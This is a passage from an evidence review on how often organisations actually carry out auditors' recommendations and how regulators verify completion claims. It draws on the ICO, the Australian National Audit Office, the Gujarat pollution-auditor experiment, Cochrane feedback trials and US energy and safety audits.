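Legal power does not guarantee good follow-up either. Transparency International Bangladesh, an anti-corruption group, said that government factory inspections had halved in a year and that some inspectors' audits were unreliable because of bribery.

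The method of calculating repair rates in Bangladesh has since changed, so the newest figures may not be comparable with the 91%. Since January 2026, the RMG Sustainability Council has also reported progress on the fire, electrical, structural and boiler repairs most likely to save lives, according to the International Accord's *Progress at Covered Factories in Bangladesh*. This makes it easier to tell whether factories have left minor repairs or the most important ones until last.

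## How regulators check that a recommendation has been carried out

The completion rates reported so far come from very different checks. NIOSH sent questionnaires, police forces graded their own progress for the ICO, and the IAEA sent specialists back to nuclear plants to grade each finding.

Suppose auditors advise a police force to close the computer accounts of staff who leave. (The ICO did find that police forces and criminal justice agencies lacked regular checks on who could use their systems.) The authority could check the response in six ways, which run here from weakest to strongest:

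| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The force's own statement | The force says it now closes the accounts | Honest mistakes and false claims | Almost none |
| Documents | The force has a written procedure and perhaps a log | Whether staff follow the procedure | Reading time |
| Interviews | Staff know the procedure and describe it consistently | Lapses that staff have not noticed or would rather not mention | Staff time on both sides |
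| Return visit | How staff close an account in practice | What happens when no auditor is there | Travel, and the force's consent if the audit was voluntary |
| Sample testing | Whether the force closed the accounts of, say, 30 leavers | Rare failures, and leavers missing from the staff list | Skilled auditors with access to the systems |
| Repeating the original test | Whether the result has improved since the first audit | Problems that the original test did not cover | About as much as the original test |

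This ranking assumes that the recommendation concerns what people do. If the auditors only asked for a written policy, a copy of the policy is enough evidence. If they wanted a measurable result, they need a new measurement, such as NIOSH's test of the US Forest Service's replacement paint. An evaluator can likewise rerun a test on an AI model after the developer has changed it.

Sample testing finds common failures much more reliably than rare ones. If the force had left one in 10 leavers' accounts open, a random sample of 30 would include at least one open account about 96% of the time. If it had left one in 100 open, the chance would be 26%. The auditor also has to choose the sample, because a force that picks its own examples can pick ones that show it complied.

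Interviews work best when staff have little reason to be guarded. The ICO warns in its manual for compulsory audits that organisations may be more protective about what they disclose and may bring lawyers or note-takers. Staff are probably more candid in a voluntary audit, at least until they expect enforcement.

### What the ICO checks and what it leaves unchecked

When the ICO follows up a consensual audit, it relies mainly on how the organisation grades its own progress. It asks for supporting documents only on urgent and high-priority recommendations, and accepts a commentary on the rest.

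In the police programme, organisations could therefore report nearly a third of the recommendations complete without sending proof. The ICO sensibly concentrates its time on the riskier items, but a mistaken claim about a lower-priority item would probably go uncorrected. The ICO's quarterly totals combine claims that required proof with claims that did not.

Documents can also fail to show whether urgent and high-priority work has been done. Some of the ICO's original findings were about what staff did in practice, such as line managers not regularly carrying out clear-desk sweeps or security spot checks. A force could respond by sending a timetable of sweeps, which would not show whether anyone had done them. Completed check sheets would be better evidence, but a manager can fill those in without doing the checks. The ICO's description of its follow-ups mentions no interviews or site visits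 that might reveal this, and the ICO says only that the follow-ups gave it "a level of assurance".

The ICO is stricter when it lets an organisation fix serious breaches voluntarily after a compulsory audit. The organisation must accept every recommendation and submit evidence on each one at agreed intervals, starting straight away. This takes more of the auditors' time than a single review after six to 12 months, but it lets them point out weak evidence while the organisation is still working on the problem.

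The ICO's internal auditors have also used stronger methods on the ICO than the ICO used on the police. According to a follow-up report published by the ICO (2021), they used sample testing, observation and discussions with staff to confirm that the ICO had implemented all 25 recommendations then due. But they were checking only one organisation, and the ICO would need many more auditors to do the same for every organisation it audits.

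### How many claims survive a second look

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which audits the federal government, has repeatedly gone back to agencies to examine recommendations they had agreed to carry out. These audits are not voluntary, but agencies can disagree with the recommendations, as they can after a consensual audit. The results show how often a claim of completion is wrong:

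| Recommendations examined | Total | Fully or adequately implemented | Largely | Partly | Not implemented, or not adequately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed complete, several earlier audits | 72 | 42 | 11 | 14 | 5 |
| Claimed complete, two Indigenous affairs agencies, August 2024 | 17 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Claimed or not, four departments, 2013 | 48 | 33 | – | 10 | 5 |
| Claimed or not, Agriculture and Human Services | 28 | 18 | – | 7 | 2 |

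The 2013 results come from the ANAO's *Agencies' Implementation of Performance Audit Recommendations*. Singh's *Departments on track to implement audit recommendations* reports the figures for Agriculture and Human Services, which leave one recommendation unaccounted for.

The ANAO fully confirmed 58% of agencies' 72 claims to have implemented recommendations from earlier audits. In 14 of the 19 cases that it rated as partly or not implemented, the agency had done some of the work but claimed completion too early.

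The share of claims that survive can be used to correct a reported completion rate. Let *s* be the share of all recommendations that organisations report as complete, and let *p* be the share of those claims that testing confirms. Then:

confirmed rate = *s* × *p*

The Australian National Audit Office's (ANAO) 2024 audit covered 25 recommendations to the National Indigenous Australians Agency and Indigenous Business Australia. The agencies considered 17 of them (68%) fully implemented, but the ANAO confirmed only nine of those 17 (53%). The confirmed rate was therefore 36% of all 25 recommendations, or 44% if the two that the agencies had largely implemented are included.

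An authority that cannot check every claim could check a random sample and assume that the same share of the rest are accurate. Agencies across the Australian government reported implementing an average of 80% of the recommendations made between 2017–18 and 2021–22, according to the ANAO's *2023–24 Performance Audit Outcomes*. If 58% of those claims were accurate, the corrected rate would be about 47%. This estimate is rough because the 72 claims were not a random sample of the claims behind the 80% figure.

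The formula also assumes that organisations have completed only recommendations they claimed to have completed. But in 2013 the ANAO found seven recommendations that two departments had adequately implemented but were not tracking. If *q* is the share of unclaimed recommendations that are in fact complete, the full formula is *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *q*. In the 2024 audit *q* was zero, so *s* × *p* gives the exact answer.

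Nobody has published a value of *p* for the ICO's follow-ups. If it were also 58%, the ICO's 57% completion rate for early 2026 would fall to about 33%. The true figure may well be higher, because the ICO asks for documents on the riskier items, whereas the Australian agencies often self-reported without supporting evidence.

The ANAO found these gaps with simple checks. In the 2024 audit, it read the agencies' documents and met their staff. A stricter check might have rejected more claims. The audit still cost about A$450,000, or A$18,000 per recommendation, although that included a review of how the agencies manage recommendations in general.

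Claims about technical controls can be just as unreliable. Four Australian agencies said they had put in place the government's four compulsory defences against cyber attacks. The ANAO checked and found that only two had, according to iTnews' *AFP falls short of cyber security audit*. One of the other two, the federal police, had described its systems as fully compliant.

### Who closes a recommendation, and on what proof

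A premature claim that a recommendation is complete is more likely to go unnoticed if the organisation can close the recommendation without showing anyone the evidence. In the four departments that the ANAO examined in 2013, no audit committee required supporting documents before closure. The departments had either marked as complete or failed to track 13 of the 15 recommendations that fell short. Results were better where a deputy secretary, one of the most senior officials, had to sign off each closure, though the ANAO noted that differences in complexity also contributed.

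The two Indigenous affairs agencies closed recommendations differently. At Indigenous Business Australia, the audit committee asked for evidence in September 2022, and the agency then prepared closure reports. The ANAO later found that the agency had fully or largely implemented all four of its recommendations. The National Indigenous Australians Agency also wrote closure reports, for 11 recommendations from the Auditor-General, but one report had no supporting evidence and ten never reached the audit committee. The committee still noted all 11 recommendations as closed. The ANAO found that six were only partly implemented. Four recommendations are too few to prove that the request for evidence led to the better result at Indigenous Business Australia, but the other agency's committee could hardly have noticed the incomplete work without seeing the reports.

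In August 2024 the National Indigenous Australians Agency adopted a stricter rule. Its staff must now show that they have addressed the whole recommendation, that the work is finished and embedded, and that the evidence is sufficient. A senior official and the head of internal audit must both approve. The agency still decides for itself whether it has carried out a recommendation, as the Department for Education did after its ICO audit.

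Organisations can also close recommendations they have not carried out. A later internal audit follow-up published by the ICO (2023) reported a closure rate of 100%. The ICO had implemented 22 of the 23 recommendations and proposed to close the other, a low-priority item on financial controls. Closing it may have been reasonable, but it made the closure rate higher than the implementation rate, which was 96%.

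In 2024, the Australian government faced a backlog of unanswered reports from parliamentary committees. It gave 2,464 recommendations a standard response, which noted them and explained that too much time had passed for a proper answer. This reduced the backlog without the government agreeing to act on any of those recommendations.

Reopening a closed recommendation seems to be harder than closing it. The ANAO did not formally recommend that the National Indigenous Australians Agency reopen the six recommendations it had closed too early, and only suggested ways to improve the process. The ICO's account of the police audits gives no procedure for reopening items, although the ICO would consider using its enforcement powers if a lack of progress concerned it. Being able to reopen an item matters most for ongoing work, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave, because a force could do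 this properly until the follow-up and then stop.

### California's public schedule

In California, the public can see when an organisation and the State Auditor disagree about whether a recommendation has been carried out. The organisation must report its progress to the auditor 60 days, six months and one year after an audit report. If it has not finished after a year, it must also tell the state legislature why, or when it intends to finish. The auditor publishes the organisation's claim next to its own assessment, often with reasons.

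The California State Auditor's *Cannabis Business Licensing* examined grants that help local governments with cannabis licensing, and made nine recommendations to a state department and four local governments. These bodies claimed to have fully implemented seven (78%), but the auditor confirmed five (56%).

One of the disputed claims concerned the auditor's recommendation that the Department of Cannabis Control reconsider its 31 March 2025 deadline for local governments to spend their grants. State law allowed until 30 June. The department twice replied that it disagreed. After its deadline had passed, it reported the recommendation as fully implemented, saying that none of the remaining local governments had needed an extension. The auditor recorded that the department had not substantiated this claim, but marked the issue as "resolved".

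The auditor also labelled two other recommendations "resolved" because the grant programme was effectively over. Humboldt County had claimed full implementation without sending documents to prove it, and Long Beach had not sent its six-month response. The auditor therefore used "resolved" for advice that no longer mattered, whether or not anyone had followed it. One of the five "fully implemented" ratings was also generous. The department had left out part of what the auditor asked for, but the end of the programme had made the omission unimportant.

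A public schedule costs little compared with a return visit, and it lets readers see where the auditor and the organisation disagree. But it can't ensure that slow work is finished on time. The department's new system for tracking licence applications was not due until July 2026, almost a year after its one-year response.

### When the inspected firm pays the inspector

Even direct measurement is unreliable if the person doing it gains from a favourable result. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must have an environmental audit every year, and each plant traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor measured pollution on three visits, advised the plant on controlling it, and sent the regulator a report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing the auditors'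 incentives would make them report more honestly. These audits were compulsory, but the same conflict of interest could arise in a voluntary audit if the organisation pays for it.

The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees was enough to cover the cost of proper measurements, while plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
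- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plants, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeated ones earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The repeated readings showed that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

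The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Reported pollution rose by 0.10 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the usual variation between plants. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once also reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the whole improvement.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution again and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the comparison plants. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the overall effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty comparison plants influenced it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14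 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts in pollution. They had the most to gain from cleaning up, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Many of these plants were probably still over the limit afterwards, so a count of compliant plants would not have captured most of the benefit.

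The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when they began paying a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The plants also had reason to fear an accurate report, since the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. Where no regulator can impose such penalties, a voluntary auditor might get more accurate reports without much change in what organisations do.

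Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that Gujarat later changed its scheme to reduce conflicts of interest. India's 2025 national rules for environmental auditors adopt only part of the experiment's design. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* explains that the rules provide for auditors to be assigned at random, but companies can also hire auditors to check their own compliance. The rules leave fees to later government guidelines and do not mention the conflict of interest that payment can create. More honest reports may also have less effect where regulators are short of staff. Mongabay India reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 approved posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant.

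## What predicts full, partial or no implementation

The Gujarat experiment is unusually good evidence about audits because the researchers randomly assigned plants to the new system. Most research on why organisations follow advice has no random assignment. A statistical study can show that organisations tend to skip expensive recommendations, but these may also be more disruptive, and the disruption may be the real obstacle. Surveys of managers' reasons are weaker still, because a manager who never wanted to make a change may find it easier to blame the budget.

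Many studies also record only whether an organisation acted, so they can't explain why some organisations finish a job and others stop halfway. An organisation has to start a recommendation and then complete it:

share fully implemented = share acted on × share of those completed

A high price might stop a company from starting, for example, while a staff shortage might stop it from finishing.

### Experiments on feedback to clinicians

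Hospitals and clinics often measure how closely staff follow recommended practice and then show them the results. Researchers call this audit and feedback. *Audit and feedback*, a review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, covers 292 randomised trials. The latest edition appeared in 2026, but its analysis includes only studies found by June 2020. Doctors received the feedback in 81% of the trials, most often about prescribing or ordering tests.

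In 177 of the studies, researchers compared clinicians who received feedback with others who did not, and measured how often each group followed the recommended practice. On average, feedback raised adherence by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). The median improvement was 2.7 points, and about a quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline.

Cochrane rates this evidence as moderately certain. It judged 39% of the trials to be at high risk of bias. Many clinicians also received training or reminders, which may account for part of the improvement.

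The best evidence on how to design feedback comes from trials that directly compared different versions of it. Feedback tended to work better when it showed clinicians how they compared with their peers, and when it helped them identify and act on the most important problems.

For other features, Cochrane compared the results of separate trials. This is weaker evidence because the trials differed in many ways at once. Feedback tended to have a larger effect when:

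- it measured an individual's own work instead of the team's
- it compared the recipient with top performers or a benchmark
- it involved a local colleague whom the recipient already knew
- it included discussion, not just a lecture or a written report
- someone helped the recipient to engage with it
- it came with a specific plan for improvement.

Neither comparing clinicians with the average of all their peers nor involving them in writing the plan made a significant difference. The second finding is relevant to data protection audits because the ICO asks organisations to draw up their own plans. A plan may still help, but the trials give no clear evidence that it works better when the recipient helps to write it.

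Unexpectedly, trials that gave feedback more than once found smaller effects than trials that gave it once. An earlier Cochrane review of 140 trials had found the opposite, according to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*. Researchers may have chosen repeated feedback for harder problems, which would make it look less effective than it is. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether a regulator should repeat its advice. It is even less informative about follow-up audits, which also let the regulator check what an organisation has done.

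Clinicians who started from a lower level improved more, presumably because they had more room to improve. However, badly run organisations do not necessarily complete more of their recommendations. A hospital that goes from 30% to 50% compliance has improved more than one that goes from 85% to 90%, but still has much more left to do.

#### How far the results apply to organisations

The trials are better evidence about habits, such as whether staff lock their screens, than about large projects. A doctor can prescribe a different drug at the next appointment, but a police force that wants to replace its records system needs a budget, a supplier and the agreement of several departments. The trials' 6.2 points measure the improvement that feedback caused, so they aren't directly comparable with the ICO's 57% completion rate, which includes changes that organisations might have made anyway.

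The finding about individual feedback may be the hardest to transfer, because an audit report goes to the whole organisation and staff may assume that someone else will deal with it. Naming a person responsible for each action, as the ICO requires, probably reduces this problem, though the trials did not test it.

The ICO rated most of the 67 recommendations in an average police audit urgent or high priority, so the ratings do little to help a manager decide where to start. Picking out the five most important actions would take little effort, and the trials give some reason to expect it to help.

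### Cost and savings in energy audits

Free energy audits of American factories provide much better evidence about organisations. *Information programs for technology adoption* (Anderson and Newell, 2004) studies a US Department of Energy programme that sends engineering students and academics to small and medium-sized manufacturers that have expressed an interest. The team inspects the plant and recommends projects, such as more efficient lighting or motors, with an estimated cost and annual saving for each. The manufacturer decides which to carry out.

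The study covered 38,920 recommended projects at 9,034 plants between 1981 and 2000. The average project would cost $7,400 and save about $5,600 a year. Plants adopted 53% of the projects.

The count of adopted projects is generous because it includes some that plants had only planned or partly carried out. The teams phoned the plants, usually six to nine months after the assessment, and recorded a project as adopted if the plant had carried it out or would definitely do so within 12 months of the call. Partial adoption was sometimes the better choice, though. One plant installed half of the recommended lighting and got 75% of the predicted savings.

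Anderson and Newell did not calculate how many plants adopted everything, but their figures allow an estimate:

| What the plant adopted | Approximate number of plants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every project in the sample | 1,960 | 22% |
| Some of the projects | 5,263 | 58% |
| None | 1,810 | 20% |

Most plants therefore adopted some of the audit's recommendations but not all. The plants had only about four projects each on average, so adopting all of them was much easier than completing a list of 67.

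#### What made a plant adopt a project

To find out which projects plants preferred, Anderson and Newell used a fixed-effects logit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In simplified form:

Pr(plant adopts project) = Λ(*b*₁ ln *C* + *b*₂ (ln *C*)² + *b*₃ ln *S* + *b*₄ (ln *S*)² + project type + plant effect)

Here *C* is the project's estimated cost and *S* its estimated annual saving, each relative to the average. The function Λ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The squared terms let the effect of cost or savings change as projects get larger.

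The plant effect is the most useful part because it accounts for everything that is the same for all of a plant's projects, such as its size, its managers' enthusiasm and the skill of the visiting team. The model therefore compares projects within the same plant, which removes much of the distortion from enthusiastic plants. Plants that adopted everything or nothing drop out because they offer no contrast between projects, leaving 26,068 projects at 5,263 plants. Models that kept the excluded plants gave similar overall results.

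A 10% increase in cost lowered the chance of adoption by about 0.8 percentage points, while a 10% increase in annual savings raised it by about 0.6. Plants therefore gave cost about 40% more weight than savings. If an average project cost twice as much and saved twice as much, it would pay for itself just as quickly, but the model implies that a plant would be about two percentage points less likely to adopt it.

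Plants were also more likely to adopt projects with a shorter payback period (the time a project takes to pay for itself). They adopted about 65% of the projects that would pay for themselves within days and about 40% of those that would take nine years. Even so, they turned down about a third of the projects with the shortest paybacks.

Plants that adopted some projects but not others typically required a payback of 1.2 years or less. For a project that lasts ten years, this means requiring a return of about 80% a year. Manufacturers have said in surveys that they use similar cut-offs for other investments, so the plants were probably not applying a stricter test to the auditors' advice.

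The type of project affected adoption even after allowing for cost and savings. Plants were nine percentage points more likely to adopt changes to motor systems than to adopt building projects such as lighting. Relative to building projects, they were 17 points less likely to adopt changes to heating and cooling systems and ten points less likely to change their operations, for example by rescheduling work, although operational changes were usually cheap. Anderson and Newell suggest that these changes may have hidden costs, such as a temporary shutdown.

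The study's main weakness is that the costs and savings are the auditors' estimates. If the students were worse at estimating costs than savings, as some people involved in the programme suggested, the model would understate how much cost matters. The data are also more than 25 years old, though organisations probably still prefer cheap projects with quick returns.

#### The reasons plants gave

The teams also asked why plants had not adopted projects. They recorded at least one reason for 12,147 projects between 1991 and 2000, including:

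| Reason | Share of projects not adopted |
|---|---|
| Still considering it | 27.1% |
| Too expensive initially | 7.1% |
| Not enough staff to analyse or carry it out | 6.8% |
| Cash flow | 6.7% |
| Not worthwhile | 5.7% |
| Will carry it out later | 5.3% |
| Disagreed with the recommendation | 2.4% |
| Bureaucratic restrictions | 2.0% |

Up to a third of the projects recorded as not adopted were therefore undecided or postponed. Open disagreement was about as rare as in the police audits, where forces rejected 3% of recommendations. Many of the other reasons are ambiguous. A plant that says it lacks staff may have too few people, or it may have decided to use them for something else.

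The savings in the model are largely absent in data protection. A complete record of processing activities may prevent a breach or a fine, but it rarely brings immediate savings. If organisations give even certain, measurable savings less weight than upfront costs, they probably give still less weight to a breach that may never happen. Reducing the cost of carrying out recommendations could then be more effective than repeating why they matter. For example, a regulator could supply a template contract, or negotiate once with a software company that supplies many police forces.

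### Past compliance and the threat of enforcement

Energy auditors can only offer advice, but many regulators can also punish. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined whether organisations that had committed to self-regulation followed through. Making such a commitment is similar to accepting a recommendation, because both are easier than following through.

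Organisations with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make use of an organisation's own sense that it ought to comply, but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

Past compliance is a useful predictor because a regulator often knows it before an audit starts. The ICO could, for example, schedule earlier follow-ups for organisations it had already reprimanded. But the finding does not explain why organisations with poor records fall short. They may be unwilling to comply, or they may have too few staff or outdated systems, which a threat would do little to fix.

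### The ICO's use of its powers

If organisations carry out voluntary recommendations because they fear enforcement, they should carry out fewer when enforcement weakens. The ICO's record offers a rough test. *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25* (Erdos, 2025) reports that the ICO opened 43 investigations under the UK GDPR in 2024/25, down from 285 the year before. Reprimands fell from 31 to nine. The ICO issued two fines and no enforcement notices, which are binding orders to comply. Erdos calls this a "severe and serious weakening" of regulation and contrasts it with Germany and Spain, where data protection authorities impose many hundreds of fines and other formal measures each year.

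The share of recommendations that organisations completed did not obviously collapse. They had completed 57% of the accepted recommendations that the ICO followed up in early 2026, compared with more than 48% in the police follow-ups of 2021 and 2022. If the 2026 follow-ups also came six to 12 months after the reports, many of the organisations would have received their recommendations during or shortly after the year of weak enforcement.

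This is weak evidence that enforcement doesn't matter. The organisations and their recommendations differed between the two periods, and organisations that volunteer for an audit may need less threat of enforcement to act. They may also respond to the regulator's power to enforce rather than to how often it has used that power lately, which few managers are likely to check before deciding whether to finish a training programme.

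Enforcement also recovered quickly. In 2025/26 the ICO issued eight UK GDPR penalty notices worth £32.4 million, according to *The ICO at a turning point* by Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues. MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026) puts the year's data protection fines at £33.8 million, including more than £14 million for Reddit. More than half of the total was still under appeal.

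Large fines for technology companies may have little effect on a council or a police force. With public bodies, the ICO prefers early involvement, backed by warnings, reprimands and enforcement notices, according to its *Objective 1*. The fall in reprimands and the lack of enforcement notices in 2024/25 probably mattered more to these bodies than the number of fines.

The ICO's enforcement of freedom of information law has moved in the opposite direction. Local Government Lawyer reports that since 2022 the ICO has issued 24 enforcement notices and 36 practice recommendations, which are formal but non-binding. Eight of the notices came in 2025/26 and dealt with backlogs of almost 2,500 requests. The ICO says it took more enforcement action under the Freedom of Information Act in three years than in all the Act's previous history. Comparing completion rates after freedom of information audits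 with those after data protection audits would therefore be a better test of whether enforcement matters, but the ICO's totals do not allow it.

### Two police forces with the same audit

One of these freedom of information audits led to formal action against both of the forces involved. In November 2023 the ICO carried out a consensual audit of Dorset Police and Devon and Cornwall Police, which share a freedom of information service. The two forces had similar problems but received different treatment:

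| | Devon and Cornwall Police | Dorset Police |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered within the legal time limit | 39 to 65% between 2022 and 2024 | About 50% from January to October 2024 |
| Backlog | 251 older requests in June 2024 | 59 overdue requests in October 2024 |
| Internal reviews completed on time | 0 to 22% on average | None within 40 working days |
| ICO's response | Binding enforcement notice, July 2024 | Non-binding practice recommendation, December 2024 |

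Local Government Lawyer reports that Devon and Cornwall's backlog more than tripled in the six months after the audit, from 77 requests to 251. The ICO ordered Devon and Cornwall to publish an action plan within 30 days and clear the backlog within six months.

The ICO monitored Dorset Police for about a year after the audit. The force's performance improved from January to March 2024 and then fell back. Dorset blamed staff shortages, recruitment difficulties and a rise in requests, according to the ICO's *Practice Recommendation* (2024). The force acknowledged its poor performance and sent the ICO regular updates, but the possibility of enforcement had not prevented the decline.

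The ICO then made eight more recommendations. It told Dorset to provide enough staff, make clear who should act when an answer was late, and publish a plan for answering at least 90% of requests on time. The ICO cannot directly enforce this advice either, but it warned that ignoring it could lead to a breach of the Act and then to an enforcement notice. It gave the force until 1 April 2025 to confirm it had complied.

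The ICO said it had not issued an enforcement notice because Dorset had been open about its problems and had a smaller backlog than some comparable forces. Dorset therefore got more time by cooperating, which gives organisations a good reason to be honest with auditors but may also let a friendly organisation put off expensive work for longer than a hostile one could.

Organisations also find it hard to predict when unfinished work will lead to formal action. In February 2024 the ICO issued a practice recommendation to the Department for Education, which was answering 81% of requests on time, a much better record than Dorset's. In December it issued one to Staffordshire Police, which had a backlog and, according to the ICO (2024), no action plan to clear it. A backstop power probably influences an organisation more if the organisation knows what will trigger it.

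One force received a binding order and the other non-binding advice, but comparing their later results would not reliably show which works better. The ICO gave the order to the force with the larger backlog. The forces also share a service, and Devon & Cornwall Police published a joint plan that combines the outstanding actions for both, so an improvement that the order brought about in one force could have helped the other.

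The joint plan does show that some of the audit's recommendations remained unfinished more than a year later, since it lists them alongside the practice recommendation of December 2024. (It dates the audit to November 2024, a year later than the ICO does, apparently by mistake.)

Local oversight reveals little about what happened next. The office of Dorset's police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force, attends a meeting where the action plan is discussed. But it said in *Freedom of Information Request Reference No 2025-26-048* that it held no performance reports on the subject and that assessing the plan was a matter for the ICO.

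### Staff, suppliers and who has to agree

Dorset's explanation is plausible because extra staff had helped it before. In a separate case, the ICO reprimanded the force for responding slowly to people's requests for their own personal data. Dorset had increased its staffing in April 2023, and by November its outstanding requests had been waiting less time. The ICO accepted that new staff need training before they can reduce a backlog much. One case isn't enough to separate the effect of the new staff from that of the regulator's attention, but the delay of several months suggests that even a willing organisation may not finish the work by a six-month follow-up.

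Staff shortages can also undo completed work. Answering requests on time is a continuing task, so a force can meet the target in March and miss it in June. The ICO recommended that Dorset train enough people to keep up its performance if key staff left.

Audited organisations have given the ICO other reasons for delay, including supplier contracts, old computer systems, budgets and workplace culture. These obstacles probably lead to different results. An organisation with thousands of contracts can update them one at a time, so it will probably have updated some of them by any follow-up. One that depends on an old system may be unable to delete records automatically until it buys a replacement, and could make no progress for years and then finish all at once. Cultural problems are the easiest to miss, because an organisation can adopt the recommended policy in full while its staff carry on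 as before.

The organisations gave these reasons themselves. In the IMF's survey, national authorities also gave their own reasons, most often blaming politics and sometimes a lack of capacity.

The IMF's list of 26 recommendations to the euro area is more informative about politics, because it records what happened to each one. If partial implementation counts as action, the formula at the start of the section gives:

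| Who had to act | Share acted on | Share of those completed | Share fully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers or the Commission, alone or with others | 47% | 25% | 12% |
| Specialist authorities only | 89% | 63% | 56% |

Recommendations that needed political agreement were therefore started less often and fully implemented less often. If the need for agreement had made no difference, a gap in full implementation at least this large in the specialists' favour would have arisen by chance only about 3% of the time. That figure is too low, because it treats the recommendations as independent when five of them depended partly on the same draft law. Recommendations to lawmakers may also have been more ambitious, which could explain some of the gap.

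Even within a single organisation, a recommendation can be delayed when several departments must act on it. For example, a data protection officer can rewrite a policy alone but needs every department's help to map the organisation's data. Auditors could record how many departments or outside bodies must act on each recommendation. This would take minutes and might predict delay better than the priority rating does.

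Implementation also depends on how much effort a task requires over time. In the NIOSH survey, employers acted much more often on housekeeping than on health checks for workers, though the survey cannot show which they were more likely to finish.

### The predictors compared

The table lists the predictors roughly in order of strength of evidence. "Degree of change" means researchers measured how much behaviour changed, not whether an organisation completed a recommendation.

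| Predictor | Direction | Best evidence | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with peers; help in choosing priorities | More change | Randomised trials of different kinds of feedback, reviewed by Cochrane | Degree of change among clinicians |
| Independent auditors with a reason to be accurate | More change where a regulator can punish | The Gujarat experiment | Degree of change in pollution |
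| Upfront cost | Higher cost, less adoption | Within-plant comparison by Anderson and Newell | Action from inaction only |
| Annual savings | Higher savings, more adoption, but with less weight than cost | Within-plant comparison by Anderson and Newell | Action from inaction only |
| Poor record of compliance | Less follow-through | Statistical study by Short and Toffel | Kept from unkept commitments |
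| Action plan, known colleague, individual feedback | More change | Comparison between trials by Cochrane | Degree of change among clinicians |
| Repeated feedback | Unclear | Two Cochrane reviews with opposite results | Degree of change among clinicians |
| Need for political agreement | Less implementation | The IMF's record of 26 euro area recommendations | Both action from inaction and full from partial |
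| Continuing expense or effort | Less action | NIOSH's survey of workplaces | Action from inaction only |
| Staff shortage | Slower work, and sometimes a relapse | Dorset Police, and reasons given by factories and national authorities | Probably full from partial |
| Backstop power | Probably more implementation, if organisations expect the regulator to use it | Individual cases; the ICO's changing enforcement record is inconclusive | Unknown |

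## Whether carrying out recommendations reduces harm

An organisation can complete most of its auditors' recommendations and cause as much harm as before. It may have finished only the easy items, changed its paperwork but not its practice, or followed advice that was wrong. A simple model separates these cases. Suppose auditors make *n* recommendations, each aimed at a different source of harm. For recommendation *i*, let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the organisation has implemented it and 0 if not. Let *h*ᵢ be the share of all harm that it addresses, and *e*ᵢ the fraction of that harm it prevents in practice. Then:

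implementation rate = (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ) ÷ *n*

reduction in harm = *x*₁*h*₁*e*₁ + … + *x*ₙ*h*ₙ*e*ₙ

A factory might receive ten recommendations. Nine concern procedures that each address 1% of injuries, and the tenth is to fit machine guards, which address 40%. If the advice works perfectly, a factory that follows only the nine has an implementation rate of 90% and 9% fewer injuries, while one that fits only the guards has a rate of 10% and 40% fewer injuries. If nobody reads the nine procedures, or if the auditors misjudged the cause of the injuries, a rate of 90% prevents no injuries.

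Workplace safety is a good field for studying whether carrying out recommendations reduces harm, because injuries are fairly common and compensation systems record them. However, most of the research measures the effect of a visit rather than the effect of each completed recommendation. If injuries do not fall after a visit, the employer may have ignored the advice, or the advice may not have helped.

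### Random inspections in California and nationwide

The best causal evidence comes from compulsory inspections, so it cannot show what purely voluntary advice would achieve. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state regulator had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not picked. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% (95% confidence interval about 2 to 16%) and the cost of injuries by 26% (about 8 to 40%). (The published intervals appear to be on a logarithmic scale, and these are the equivalent percentages.)

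Every employer was in a hazardous industry and had a single site and at least ten workers. The researchers used workers' compensation claims instead of employers' own injury logs because inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs, which can make injuries appear to rise. Levine (2012), testifying to Congress about the study, said there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years.

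The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence as moderate. The regulator randomly chose which workplaces to inspect, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from and had to find comparison workplaces themselves.

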